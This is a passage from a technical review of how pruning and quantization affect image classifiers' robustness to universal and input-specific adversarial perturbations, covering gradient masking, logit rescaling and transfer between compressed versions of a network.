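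Jordao and Pedrini came close to this comparison in a 2021 study of input-specific attacks, which Pavlitska and colleagues describe in their review. They compared pruned networks with networks defended by mixup, cutout and other augmentations, and pruning gave one of the best average improvements. However, they fine-tuned the pruned networks on augmented images, so their main comparison also mixes the two causes. In a separate test, they removed single filters without adjusting the remaining weights, and this alone could improve robustness. That test isolates the effect of pruning, but the pruning was very light and the attacks were not universal.

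### Evidence from input-specific attacks

Far more studies have tested input-specific attacks on pruned networks than universal ones. These studies are indirect evidence here, but they cover more architectures and much heavier pruning.

The main theoretical argument for pruning concerns how quickly a network's output can change. Let g_y(x) be the score that a network gives to the class it chooses for image x, and g_k(x) the score of another class k. The difference between them is the margin. Let L_k be the local Lipschitz constant, the greatest rate at which this margin can change near x. No perturbation η within that neighbourhood can change the answer if

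‖η‖ ≤ min over k of (g_y(x) − g_k(x)) / L_k

If the closest rival class has a margin of 6 and a Lipschitz constant L_k of 2, no perturbation with a norm up to 3 can change the prediction, including a universal one. A network becomes more robust if its margins grow or its Lipschitz constants shrink.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* that deleting weights lowers an upper limit on L_k. Their theorem assumes random deletion, but most pruning methods remove the weights with the smallest magnitudes, which contribute least to the limit. In a linear unit with weights of 0.5, −0.3, 0.02 and −0.01, a perturbation that changes each input by at most ε can shift the sum by up to 0.83ε. Removing the two smallest weights halves the number of weights but lowers the maximum shift only to 0.80ε.

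Further training can also undo the benefit. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) proves that, in reinforcement learning, pruning alone never reduces guaranteed robustness. But training updates can enlarge the remaining weights, so robustness can still fall in practice. In one task, which used a simulated hopping robot, robustness rose until about 40% pruning, after which performance declined even without an attack.

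Guo and colleagues pruned image classifiers by repeatedly removing the smallest weights and retraining. They used two small networks on MNIST and two deeper ones on CIFAR-10, and separately trained ten unpruned versions of each deeper network. As sparsity (the share of weights that are zero) increased, robustness to four attacks rose up to a threshold and then fell. They did not test projected gradient descent (PGD), a stronger attack than the single-step attacks they used.

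Other researchers disagree about whether pruning helps. Pavlitska and colleagues report that Jordao and Pedrini also found an improvement, again without testing PGD. An unpublished 2018 study by Wang, Ding and colleagues found that pruned networks were less robust than the originals to the fast gradient sign method, and that PGD defeated both. The review attributes part of the disagreement to retraining, because most networks in the studies it covers were more robust when they were retrained after pruning.

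More recent results make retraining a doubtful explanation. *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2024) found that ordinary fine-tuning recovered no robustness in pruned networks that had not been trained to resist attacks. Adversarial fine-tuning, which trains the network on attacked images with their correct labels, brought compressed networks to within about 5% of the robustness of compressed networks with full adversarial training after three epochs. Barsbey and colleagues found that fine-tuning after pruning can make a network more vulnerable, because robustness deteriorated much faster than clean accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning, which Matachana and colleagues used after post-training pruning, rewards only correct answers on clean images, so it does not directly train for robustness.

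*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models* reports that removing 10% to 50% of the filters leaves robustness almost unchanged. But its attacks were generated on the unpruned networks, so it measures transfer and cannot show how a pruned network responds to an attack made for it. Many of its tests also used attacks too strong to reveal a difference. PGD reduced the accuracy of all four unpruned CIFAR-10 networks to between 7% and 8%, using a listed budget of 0.3. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, this equals about 77 on the 0-to-255 scale, nearly ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8.

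One of the seven attacks in that benchmark is universal, and it left two networks with enough accuracy for a comparison. VGG-19 classified 49.4% of the perturbed images correctly before pruning and between 47.3% and 50.6% after pruning by Euclidean norm. MobileNet's accuracy on the perturbed images rose from 58.8% to 64.9% after it lost 10% of its filters, but its clean accuracy also rose, from 79.2% to 83.7%. As a share of clean accuracy, its accuracy on perturbed images rose only from 74% to 78%, and this improvement disappeared at 50% pruning.

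### Moderate and extreme pruning

Much of the disagreement makes more sense given how much each researcher pruned. Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021), in *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, computed every attack on the pruned network itself. They trained a ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, then repeatedly removed half of the remaining weights and retrained. The table shows the network's accuracy on clean images and under PGD when they removed the smallest weights across the whole network. The PGD budgets are on the 0 to 255 scale.

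| Weights removed | Clean accuracy | PGD, ε = 0.5 | PGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 85.57% | 55.23% | 34.77% |
| 50% | 86.21% | 56.88% | 37.73% |
| 75% | 86.58% | 56.25% | 34.69% |
| 87.5% | 86.82% | 52.42% | 25.78% |
| 93.75% | 86.01% | 42.81% | 15.78% |

Accuracy under the stronger attack fell by more than half between 50% and 93.75% pruning, but clean accuracy stayed above its original level throughout, so checking clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the drop. The small gain at 50% is much less certain than the later drop. The figures are averages over five training runs, but the researchers tested each ResNet-18 on only 256 images, so three percentage points is about eight images.

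Guo and colleagues found the same danger in two heavily pruned networks from earlier work by two of the team. The first, with 98.2% of its weights removed, was more accurate than its original under the fast gradient sign method (38% against 27%), but the average distance to the nearest error found by DeepFool fell from 1.39 to 1.11. The second, with 99.1% removed, did worse on both measures, and its average distance fell from 2.72 to 1.74. The first network therefore looks stronger or weaker than its original depending on the attack.

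The formula for the safe perturbation size suggests why robustness can fall before accuracy. Accuracy depends only on which class has the highest score. If pruning lowers the right class's score from 9 to 5 and raises its nearest rival's from 3 to 4, the network is still correct, but the margin shrinks from 6 to 1. Even if pruning also halves L_k from 2 to 1, the safe size falls from 3 to 1. Moderate pruning of an oversized network may lower L_k while the remaining weights preserve the margins. Extreme pruning may leave just enough capacity to classify clean images correctly, with little left to keep the decision boundaries far from them.

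Merkle and colleagues suggest a further reason why mild pruning helps. Adversarial examples may exploit regions of input space that contain few training images, and the least important weights may disproportionately affect the network's behaviour there. They present this as a conjecture and did not test it.

The thresholds also depend on what is removed. Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, pruned adversarially trained networks and then repeated the adversarial training. A VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 began with 78.6% clean accuracy and 44.7% accuracy under PGD. It scored 79.8% and 44.4% with 90% of its individual weights removed, chosen across the whole network, but 69.4% and 41.2% with 90% of the filters in each layer removed. However, Merkle and colleagues found that filter-pruned networks were consistently the most robust under an attack that limits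 the Euclidean length of the perturbation.

Barsbey and colleagues tested filter pruning on two versions of an adversarially trained ResNet-18, one of which was also trained to concentrate its weights in a few filters. This version kept its clean accuracy and robustness much better under heavy pruning than the ordinary version did, but the extra training also had a drawback, because this version did not match the unpruned ordinary version at any pruning rate.

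If the UAP study's stated pruning rates are correct, its pruning was mild by these standards, and its finding of no clear effect on untargeted UAPs fits the results for input-specific attacks at similar pruning rates. The studies of 90% sparsity and above found a loss of robustness, but they did not test universal attacks, so that loss may or may not extend to UAPs.

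## Does quantization protect a network, or only hide its gradients?

Quantization mostly hid the gradients in the one test of universal attacks that checked for this effect. On CIFAR-10, the quantized networks of Matachana and colleagues resisted UAPs computed on those same networks (a white-box attack), but a UAP computed on a pruned network did far more damage to them under the same limit on perturbation size. So the white-box attack had missed perturbations that work. The reason it missed them is less certain, because nobody seems to have repeated the test with a universal attack adapted to quantized networks.

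### Additive powers of two and DoReFa-Net

Matachana and colleagues used additive powers-of-two (APoT) quantization, which Li, Dong and Wang (2019) introduced in *Additive Powers-of-Two Quantization*. Most weights in a trained layer are close to zero, and a few are much larger. Levels at powers of two (1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on) suit this pattern because they are dense near zero, and hardware can multiply by them efficiently by shifting bits. But with powers of two alone, extra bits add levels only near zero. With 5 bits, the two smallest positive levels are 2⁻¹⁵ and 2⁻¹⁴, while a weight of 0.75 must still be rounded to 1/2 or 1.

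APoT's sums of powers of two fill the gaps between the larger levels. For 4-bit values without a sign, the levels are

level = γ(p₀ + p₁), with p₀ from {0, 1, 1/4, 1/16} and p₁ from {0, 1/2, 1/8, 1/32}

The factor γ makes the highest level equal to a clipping threshold α. If α is 1, γ is 2/3, the lowest four of the 16 levels are 0, 0.021, 0.042 and 0.063, and the highest four are 0.667, 0.688, 0.75 and 1. Evenly spaced 4-bit levels would be 0.067 apart. Weights need one bit for their sign, so a 2-bit weight can only be −α, 0 or α.

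APoT clips values beyond a threshold α to α. A low threshold distorts the large weights, and a high one leaves too few quantization levels for the small weights, so APoT learns the threshold during training. Li and colleagues also normalize each layer's weights to zero mean and unit variance before rounding, which makes the threshold easier to learn.

DoReFa-Net, Zhou and colleagues' quantization scheme, spaces its levels evenly. It first passes the weights through tanh, which compresses the largest ones. With a single bit, each weight keeps its sign and takes the average magnitude of the layer's weights, so 0.5, −0.3, 0.1 and −0.1 become 0.25, −0.25, 0.25 and −0.25. DoReFa-Net also needs activations between 0 and 1, so it applies a bounded function to them before rounding.

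### The derivative of a staircase

Rounding turns a smooth function into a step function. With 2-bit DoReFa-Net activations, the output jumps at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, where it has no derivative, and is flat everywhere else, where its derivative is zero. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is a product of the derivatives of all the operations in between, so a layer whose derivatives are all zero makes the gradient zero.

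The straight-through estimator keeps the rounding when the network computes its answer but ignores it when the program computes the gradient:

∂L/∂r = ∂L/∂r_out

Here r is the value before rounding and r_out the value after it. In effect, the estimator replaces the staircase with a straight line of slope 1. Suppose the loss rises by 0.8 for each unit of r_out. The estimator predicts that moving r from 0.37 to 0.40 will raise the loss by 0.024, but the true change is zero because r_out stays the same. For a move from 0.48 to 0.52, it predicts a rise of 0.032, but r_out jumps by 1/3, so the loss rises by about 0.27. These errors may partly cancel over thousands of activations, and training with the estimator works, but they can still give an attack a poor direction.

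Rounding a network's activations can hide gradients from an attacker because it makes the loss change in steps as the image changes. Rounding only the weights doesn't have this effect, since they stay constant during an attack. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moëllic and Dutertre, 2019) studied input-specific attacks. It attributed severe gradient masking to activation quantization and concluded that quantization alone offers poor protection. According to a summary by Shrestha and Großmann in *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks*, masking weakened the fast gradient sign method, but the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, remained effective. Quantizing only the weights gave no protection.

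### A stronger attack from outside

Matachana and colleagues computed UAPs on their 2-, 3- and 4-bit CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 10. These UAPs had a UER of about 54% to 63% on those same networks, while UAPs from the full network and the networks with post-training pruning reached 67% or more on them. The strongest result in their workshop slides came from PP2, the network with its second block pruned, whose UAP reached 77% to 79% on the quantized networks.

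An attacker with full access to a network can use any pattern, including one computed elsewhere, so the best pattern for a network must be at least as strong as the best transferred one. For each quantized network, some pattern within the budget causes at least 77% errors, but the white-box search reached only 63% or less. The search therefore fell short by at least 14 percentage points. The true shortfall could be larger, since there is no evidence that the PP2 pattern is the best possible one.

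The lack of repeated runs matters less here than in comparisons between networks, because both patterns attack the same network and one effective pattern is enough to prove that the network is vulnerable to it. The gap remains after correcting for errors on clean images. The networks' own UAPs turned about 49% to 60% of their correct answers into errors, while the PP2 pattern did so for about 75% to 77%.

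The comparison proves that the search failed, and gradient masking is the most likely reason. Matachana and colleagues suggest that quantization may smooth the decision surface and shrink the gradients near each image. But the search could also have missed the best pattern because it made too few passes over the data or used an unsuitable step size. The researchers did not report trying other settings.

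Rounding can protect a network by removing small disturbances, but mainly at small perturbation budgets. In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025), 2-bit and 4-bit versions of ResNet-34 on ImageNet kept more accuracy than the full-precision network under weak pixel-level attacks, then lost it faster as the attacks grew stronger. *Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) also found that quantization reduced the noise from small perturbations and magnified it for large ones. In the UAP study, by contrast, the networks' advantage on CIFAR-10 emerged as the budget increased. That fits a failing attack better than it fits rounding that removes the perturbation, although the evidence for such removal comes from attacks that were not universal.

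On SVHN, the quantized networks had no such advantage over the full network. Matachana and colleagues used the same architecture, quantization scheme and bit widths on both datasets, so those choices alone do not produce gradient masking. They point out that Lin, Gan and Han found the same difference between the datasets with input-specific white-box attacks, where quantized networks did better than full-precision ones on CIFAR-10 and about equally well on SVHN.

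Targeted attacks also succeeded less often on the quantized CIFAR-10 networks than on the full network for most of the ten classes. Matachana and colleagues attribute this to masking too, and expect targeted UAPs from other networks to work better. They didn't test any, so this explanation remains untested for targeted attacks.

### Saturated outputs

Quantized networks can also mask their gradients in ways other than rounding. In *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, Gupta and Ajanthan studied binary networks, whose weights take only two values, and traced the problem to gradients that vanish between the loss and the image. Part of this happens at the network's last step, the softmax, which turns raw scores (logits) into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

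The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is p − y, where p is the list of predicted probabilities and y is a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Suppose the logits for "cat", "dog" and "ship" are 120, 0 and −10, and the image shows a cat. The probability of "dog" is about e⁻¹²⁰, or 10⁻⁵², which is smaller than any positive number a 32-bit float can hold. The computer therefore stores the probabilities as 1, 0 and 0, and p − y is exactly zero. The gradient is then zero at every pixel, so a gradient-based attack makes no progress, however close the image may be to a decision boundary.

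To restore a usable gradient, Gupta and Ajanthan multiply all the logits by a positive number s before the softmax. With s = 0.02, the logits in the example become 2.4, 0 and −0.2, and the probabilities about 0.858, 0.078 and 0.064. The gradient with respect to the scaled logits is −0.142, 0.078 and 0.064, so the attack can again find which pixel changes would make "dog" or "ship" more likely. The scaling doesn't change which class has the highest score, here "cat", so the network's answers and decision boundaries stay the same.

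The scale must not be too small either, because it also multiplies the whole gradient:

∇ₓL = s · Jᵀ(p − y)

J is the table of derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels, and p now depends on s. As s approaches zero, the probabilities become equal and p − y is large, but the factor s shrinks the product toward zero. Gupta and Ajanthan propose two ways to choose s. The first sets the mean of J's singular values (the average strength with which J passes a signal) to 1, then limits s so that the probability of the true class is at most 0.99. In the example, that limit is about 0.041. The second tries a range of values of s for each image and picks the one at which the gradient is most sensitive to small changes in the image.

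The table gives the accuracy that remained when the remedy was tested with PGD at a budget of 8 on CIFAR-10, using the first rule for s.

| Network | Ordinary PGD | PGD with rescaled logits |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 26.98% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 8.57% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16, full precision | 0.04% | 0.00% |
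| VGG-16, binary weights | 47.32% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 78.01% | 0.01% |

Nearly all of the apparent robustness disappeared. Repeating the ordinary attack from 20 random starting points was much less effective, leaving the ResNet-18 with binary weights at 17.91% accuracy. Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, cut the same network to 0.41%, which is independent evidence that the robustness was false. Gupta and Ajanthan also ran the test that exposed masking in the UAP study, and found that attacks computed on a full-precision network did more damage to the binary networks than white-box attacks did.

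Rescaling had little effect on a network that was actually robust. A ResNet-18 with binary weights, trained on adversarial examples, kept 41.34% accuracy under ordinary PGD and 40.76% under the improved attack.

The results for binary weights conflict with Bernhard and colleagues' finding that quantizing only the weights gives no protection against standard attacks. Ordinary PGD failed on many images against the binary-weight networks. Rounded activations can't explain this, because these networks have no step functions between the image and the loss, but a saturated softmax can.

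Saturation could weaken a universal attack even more than an input-specific one. PGD under the max norm uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so an entry of 0.000001 produces as large a step as an entry of 0.2. A universal attack, however, averages the gradients of a batch before taking the sign. If three confidently classified images have entries of +0.000001 at some pixel and a fourth has −0.2, the fourth image alone determines the direction of the step. The confident images have almost no influence on the pattern, although the attack still has to change their classifications. This follows from the arithmetic, but no study appears to have measured it.

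It is also uncertain whether saturation caused the failure on CIFAR-10 in the UAP study. Gupta and Ajanthan mostly tested networks in which every layer was binary. On ImageNet, their binary networks had floating-point first and last layers and extra scaling factors in each layer, and they found no masking. The networks of Matachana and colleagues had 8-bit first and last layers and a learned threshold that scales each quantized layer, so in these respects they are closer to the ImageNet networks. Saturation also does not obviously explain why masking appeared on CIFAR-10 but not on SVHN, where the networks were more accurate. Measuring the logits or repeating the attack with rescaled logits would help settle this, but Matachana and colleagues did neither, although they cite the rescaling remedy.

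### A second test with universal attacks

In December 2024, Shrestha and Großmann tested five attacks, including UAPs, on quantized networks. They used DoReFa-Net to train a small convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at 1, 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 bits, and attacked each version with perturbations computed on that version. They computed UAPs with the image-by-image method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, but replaced DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method. On the 0 to 255 scale, each pixel could change by up to 153 for MNIST, enough to turn black into mid-grey or lighter, and by up to 25.5 for CIFAR-10.

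The table gives the share of images each network still classified correctly under its own UAP. The researchers used only images the network had classified correctly beforehand, so errors on unperturbed images do not affect the figures.

| Bits | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 (full precision) | 11.4% | 17.6% |
| 16 | 16.2% | 17.5% |
| 12 | 17.4% | 29.7% |
| 8 | 37.8% | 19.2% |
| 4 | 43.8% | 16.9% |
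| 2 | 55.5% | 15.4% |
| 1 | 68.3% | 11.0% |

Shrestha and Großmann conclude that quantized networks are more robust than full-precision ones to attacks based on loss gradients, including UAPs. Their MNIST results fit this claim, but on CIFAR-10 the 1-, 2- and 4-bit networks did slightly worse than the full-precision network, and only the 12-bit network did clearly better. Twelve bits allow 4,096 levels, so coarse rounding can hardly explain the 12-bit network's advantage. Each figure comes from three runs with different images, but the researchers describe only one trained network per bit width. If chance differences in training can produce the 12-point gap between 12 and 16 bits, the 6.6-point gap between full precision and 1 bit is not clear evidence of greater vulnerability either.

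The results for the fast gradient sign method on CIFAR-10 are equally puzzling. The full-precision ResNet-20 kept 11.9% accuracy, the 1-bit version 13.7% and the 16-bit version 36.7%. If coarse rounding caused the resistance, the 1-bit version should have resisted most. Other parts of DoReFa-Net, such as the tanh function applied to the weights, may matter more here than the number of quantization levels.

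On MNIST, resistance to UAPs rises steadily as the bit width falls, which is unlikely to be chance. But the researchers used the same attack settings for every bit width and describe no adaptation to quantization, such as rescaling the logits. They attribute the resistance to gradient masking but still count it as a degree of protection. Masking makes a particular attack fail, but it may not stop an attacker who uses a better method or a UAP computed on another network.

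Shrestha and Großmann also argue that the protection is real. They propose that rounding activations filters out small disturbances, so an attacker needs larger perturbations. Their main evidence comes from the CW attack and the Boundary Attack. The Boundary Attack, which needs no gradients, starts from a random image that the network already misclassifies and moves towards the original while keeping the answer wrong. This design almost guarantees success, so the useful measure is how far the final image is from the original.

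These distances only partly support the filtering argument. On MNIST, the average Euclidean distance was 5.51 for the full-precision network and 6.26 for the 1-bit network, but between 3.24 and 4.65 for the others. By this measure, the 2-bit network was easier to fool than the full-precision one, although its accuracy under a UAP was almost five times as high. On CIFAR-10, the distance was 9% to 31% greater for the quantized networks than for the full-precision one, but the largest increase was again at 12 bits. The attack ran for only 15 steps on MNIST and 12 on CIFAR-10, so more steps might have reduced any of these distances.

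The CW attack left the CIFAR-10 networks with almost no accuracy at any bit width. Its average perturbation was 0.11 long at full precision and 0.82 at 1 bit, so the 1-bit network may really be harder to attack. But the CW attack also uses gradients, so some of the increase could come from a less efficient search. Even at 1 bit, the average perturbation was less than a quarter as long as the UAP for that network.

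The MNIST results therefore leave open how much of the resistance to UAPs is real. Results from a gradient-free attack suggest some protection at 1 bit and none at 2 to 16 bits, but that attack changes each image separately, so it doesn't test UAPs directly. The study's CIFAR-10 results give no sign that low bit widths protect against UAPs.

### Attacks built for compressed networks

Earlier claims about quantization also weakened when researchers improved their attacks. As Gupta and Ajanthan recount, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa claimed in 2018 that networks with quantized weights were robust to gradient-based attacks. Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina responded in 2019 with an attack that avoids gradients by treating a binary network as a combinatorial problem. The results hinted at gradient masking, but the method was only fast enough for networks of a few layers on MNIST. In 2020, Sen, Ravindran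 and Raghunathan reported that a group of networks with different bit widths was more robust than a full-precision network. Tramèr and colleagues defeated that defence the same year with a minor change to the loss. All of this work concerned attacks on individual images.

In *Spear*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024) built an attack for compressed networks. It trains a separate network to perturb images so that a compressed network and its uncompressed original agree on the clean images but disagree on the perturbed ones. A detector network helps keep the changes hard to notice. The original network handles the perturbed images almost normally, while the compressed one gets them wrong. A company that tests a compressed network only with attacks computed on the original would miss such images.

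Some of the results are for Mask R-CNN, which locates objects in photographs and is scored by average precision (higher is more accurate). At the larger of two budgets, the original scored 35.1 under PGD and its 8-bit version 35.6, so quantization seemed slightly protective. Under Spear, the 8-bit version scored 33.1. With RetinaNet, another object detector, the 8-bit version scored 33.7 under PGD and 32.5 under Spear, still just above the original's 32.2 under PGD. PGD, a standard attack, therefore understated the vulnerability of both 8-bit networks. However, these scores do not show whether the 8-bit networks are more or less vulnerable than their originals, because Spear tries to leave the original's behaviour intact, and an attack tailored to the original might have lowered its score too.

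Spear trains a network that produces a different perturbation for each image, so it is not a universal attack. No universal attack adapted to quantized networks is known as of October 2026, although the gradient method would need only modest changes. An attacker could rescale the logits separately for each image before averaging the gradients, or start from the PP2 pattern rather than zero and keep the best pattern found. The second approach would do at least as well as the 77% to 79% that the PP2 pattern already achieves on the quantized CIFAR-10 networks, provided the attacker evaluates the patterns on the same images. An attacker could also search without gradients, for example with the genetic algorithm of Wang, Khosravy and colleagues.

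## Does a perturbation made on one version of a network work on another?

A UAP often keeps working on another version of the same network, most reliably when one version was derived from the other. Matachana and colleagues found that UAPs computed on networks pruned after training harmed the full network as much as its own UAP did, while those computed on a network with soft filter pruning (SFP) did about half as much harm. The pruning method may not explain this difference, because pruning after training starts from the full network's weights, whereas the SFP networks were trained separately, and separate training can weaken transfer even without compression.

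### How much of an attack carries over

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explain transfer through the gradients of the two networks. A small perturbation δ changes the target's loss by about δ · g_target, the sum over all pixel values of the change multiplied by the target's gradient there. An attacker who has only the source network must choose δ from the source's gradient. Under the max norm, the best choice for the source is ε · sign(g_source), so the target's loss rises by about

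gain = ε · (sign(g_source) · g_target)

Suppose an image has four pixel values, with g_source = (0.6, −0.4, 0.3, −0.1) and g_target = (0.5, −0.4, −0.2, 0.1). The signs of the source's gradient are +, −, + and −, so to first order the transferred attack raises the target's loss by ε(0.5 + 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.1) = 0.6ε. An attack computed on the target itself raises it by ε(0.5 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 1.2ε. The gradients differ in sign only at the last two values, which contribute 0.3ε of the 1.2ε, but the difference between the attacks is twice that because the transferred attack lowers the loss at those values instead of raising it.

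If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead, the transferred attack's share of the maximum gain equals the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 for gradients in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the example it is 0.73, so the transferred attack achieves 73% of the maximum gain, compared with 50% under the other norm.

In this approximation, no transferred attack can beat the best attack on the target, so the PP2 pattern's success on the quantized CIFAR-10 networks suggested gradient masking.

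Transfer also depends on the loss surface of the source, the network on which the perturbation was made. If that surface is irregular, the attack can reach a peak that the target's surface lacks. Demontis and colleagues found that simpler, more strongly regularized classifiers typically make better sources, but they did not test compressed networks.

A universal attack follows the average gradient over many images, so its transfer depends on how well the two networks' average gradients match. These could match much better than the gradients for single images, so poor alignment on single images does not prove that UAPs transfer poorly. Suppose every gradient has a part of length 1 that is the same for all images and both networks, and a perpendicular part of length 3 that varies at random with the image and the network. For one image, the cosine between the two networks' gradients is about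 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. Averaging over 100 images shrinks the random part's length to about 0.3, and the cosine rises to about 1/(1 + 0.09), or 0.92. Real gradients may not split this way, and nobody seems to have measured how well average gradients match for compressed networks.

### Pruned networks

Matachana and colleagues found that, on both datasets, UAPs were consistently effective across the full network and the three networks with post-training pruning. An attacker who extracted one of these pruned networks from a device could therefore attack the full network online about as well as someone with full access to it.

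The SFP network differed from the others both as a source of UAPs and as a target. On CIFAR-10, its UAP was only about half as harmful to the full network as the full network's own. (If "half" refers to the raw error rate, which includes errors on clean images, the SFP network's UAP caused somewhat less than half as many additional errors.) The SFP network also withstood UAPs from all the other networks noticeably better than those networks did, even though it starts with a much higher error rate on clean images.

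The paper's abstract describes transfer between pruned and full networks as "limited", which fits SFP but not post-training pruning. In their comparison with earlier work, the researchers write that transfer appeared to hold for post-training pruning and quantization.

Matachana and colleagues suggest that UAPs transfer more easily between networks with similar clean accuracy, because such networks have learned related features. The CIFAR-10 results fit this idea, since the SFP network is by far the least accurate. The SVHN results don't fit it, because the SFP networks were the ones that resisted transferred UAPs, even though their accuracy was closer to the full network's than that of the networks pruned after training.

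Their other explanation is that pruning during training changes the features a network learns. This fits the results on both datasets, but so would any other reason for the SFP networks to learn different features, such as a different random start. The altered training images could also be the cause. On SVHN, the resistance was clearer in the networks that combined SFP with mixup or cutout, and only the UAPs from those two networks failed to work on the others. Matachana and colleagues suggest that both methods pushed the networks towards different features.

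### Quantized networks

On CIFAR-10, UAPs from the full network and the networks with post-training pruning worked well on the quantized networks, but UAPs from the quantized networks had limited effect on the full and pruned networks. The second result may be poor evidence about transfer, because those UAPs were weak even on the networks they came from, probably due to gradient masking, and a weak UAP is likely to be weak on other networks too. An attacker who extracted a quantized network and used a better attack on it might do more damage to the full network.

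Shrestha and Großmann (2024), in *Properties that allow or prohibit transferability of adversarial attacks among quantized networks*, covered a wider range of bit widths. As in their study of direct attacks, they trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at full precision and at six bit widths from 1 to 16. This time they tested the attacks made on each network against all the others. They used 1,000 images that both the source and target networks classified correctly, and averaged the results of three repetitions.

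All five attacks, including UAPs, transferred poorly. The 1-bit network's UAP did the most damage on average across the targets, and the full-precision network's UAP did the least. The pattern was the same when the targets were versions of ResNet-44, a deeper network of the same family, or versions of an 11-layer network with a different design. Attacks from ResNet-20 worked no better on ResNet-44 than on the 11-layer network, so a similar design did little to help them transfer.

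The poor transfer of perturbations made on the full-precision network may have little to do with the number of bits. That network's clean accuracy was 89.1%, compared with 84.2% for the 16-bit network. Rounding to 16 bits can hardly explain a gap of five points, but the functions that DoReFa-Net applies before rounding may. If the full-precision network lacked those functions, it would differ from all six quantized networks in more than precision. The ranking of the networks as sources could also be partly due to chance, since the researchers describe only one trained network per bit width.

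Shrestha and Großmann also report that UAPs transferred better than perturbations made with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attack they used to build the UAPs. But they let the UAP change each pixel value by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and FGSM by up to 0.05. On MNIST, the limits were 0.6 for the UAP and 0.25 for FGSM. In the first-order account, doubling the limit doubles the gain.

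They justify this by arguing that people can still recognize images under a larger universal perturbation. They show MNIST digits that remain legible under a UAP of size 0.6 but not under a single-step perturbation of the same size. An attacker may therefore be able to use a larger UAP while keeping images equally legible, but these examples do not show that a UAP transfers better at the same budget.

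### Quantization shift and gradient misalignment

Researchers usually give two reasons why perturbations transfer poorly across bit widths. Bernhard and colleagues proposed both for input-specific attacks in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*.

The first is quantization shift, in which rounding can erase a change that the attack relies on. Which changes it erases depends on the bit width. Suppose an attack made on a 4-bit network moves an activation from 0.37 to 0.45. With evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1, these values round to 0.400 and 0.467, so part of the change survives. On a 2-bit network, both round to 1/3 and the change disappears. An attack made on the 2-bit network can also lose strength on the 4-bit one. Moving an activation from 0.48 to 0.52 changes the rounded value by 1/3 on the 2-bit network but by only 1/15 on the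 4-bit one.

Rounding the weights can have a similar effect. If a unit has weights 0.5 and −0.1, and a perturbation raises both inputs by 0.1, the weighted sum rises by 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If one-bit rounding keeps the signs but replaces both magnitudes with their average, 0.3, the same perturbation changes the sum by 0.03 − 0.03 = 0.

Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019), in *To Compress or Not to Compress*, add that a format with few bits may cut off large values, so weights that differ at full precision can end up at the same maximum. An attack computed on the quantized network treats these weights as equally important and may target the wrong ones in the original network.

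Quantization shift is a plausible cause of poor transfer at 1 to 4 bits, but a weak explanation at 8 bits or more, where rounding errors are very small. Zhao and colleagues found that attacks were almost equally effective at all bit widths above 8, whether they were made on the same network or another version of it. Shrestha and Großmann report poor transfer across a range of bit widths up to 16, so coarse rounding was probably not the only cause.

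The second reason is gradient misalignment. Bernhard and colleagues measured the average cosine between the loss gradients of different versions of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. It was close to zero between the full-precision version and each quantized version, and between versions with different bit widths. It was closest to zero for the networks with 1-bit weights and activations. On Demontis and colleagues' account, an attack should then lose most of its strength when transferred from one network to another.

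A cosine near zero can still matter in high dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. A cosine of 0.1 would be five times as large and would give a tenth of the maximum gain, which may be enough to change the label of an image near a decision boundary. Transfer in this study was weak, but 31% of the single-step adversarial examples that fooled the full-precision CIFAR-10 network also fooled all four versions with quantized weights and activations.

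Gradients can also align poorly between uncompressed networks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), the gradients of two uncompressed MNIST networks were only "somewhat correlated", even though the networks differed only in their random initialization. Bernhard and colleagues trained a separate network for each bit width and report no second full-precision network for comparison. Their near-zero cosine similarities therefore combine the effects of quantization and separate training.

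The two studies also disagree about 1-bit networks. Bernhard and colleagues found the worst transfer whenever the source or target had 1-bit weights and activations, while Shrestha and Großmann found that the 1-bit network was the best source of UAPs. The cause of the disagreement is unclear because the studies used different 1-bit schemes and architectures, and Bernhard and colleagues did not test UAPs.

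### Inherited weights

Zhao and colleagues found much better transfer than Bernhard and colleagues, although both studied input-specific attacks and networks quantized to as few as 4 bits. One important difference is how the two groups made their compressed networks. Zhao and colleagues started from trained networks (LeNet5 on MNIST and CifarNet on CIFAR-10), pruned individual weights or rounded weights and activations, and fine-tuned the result.

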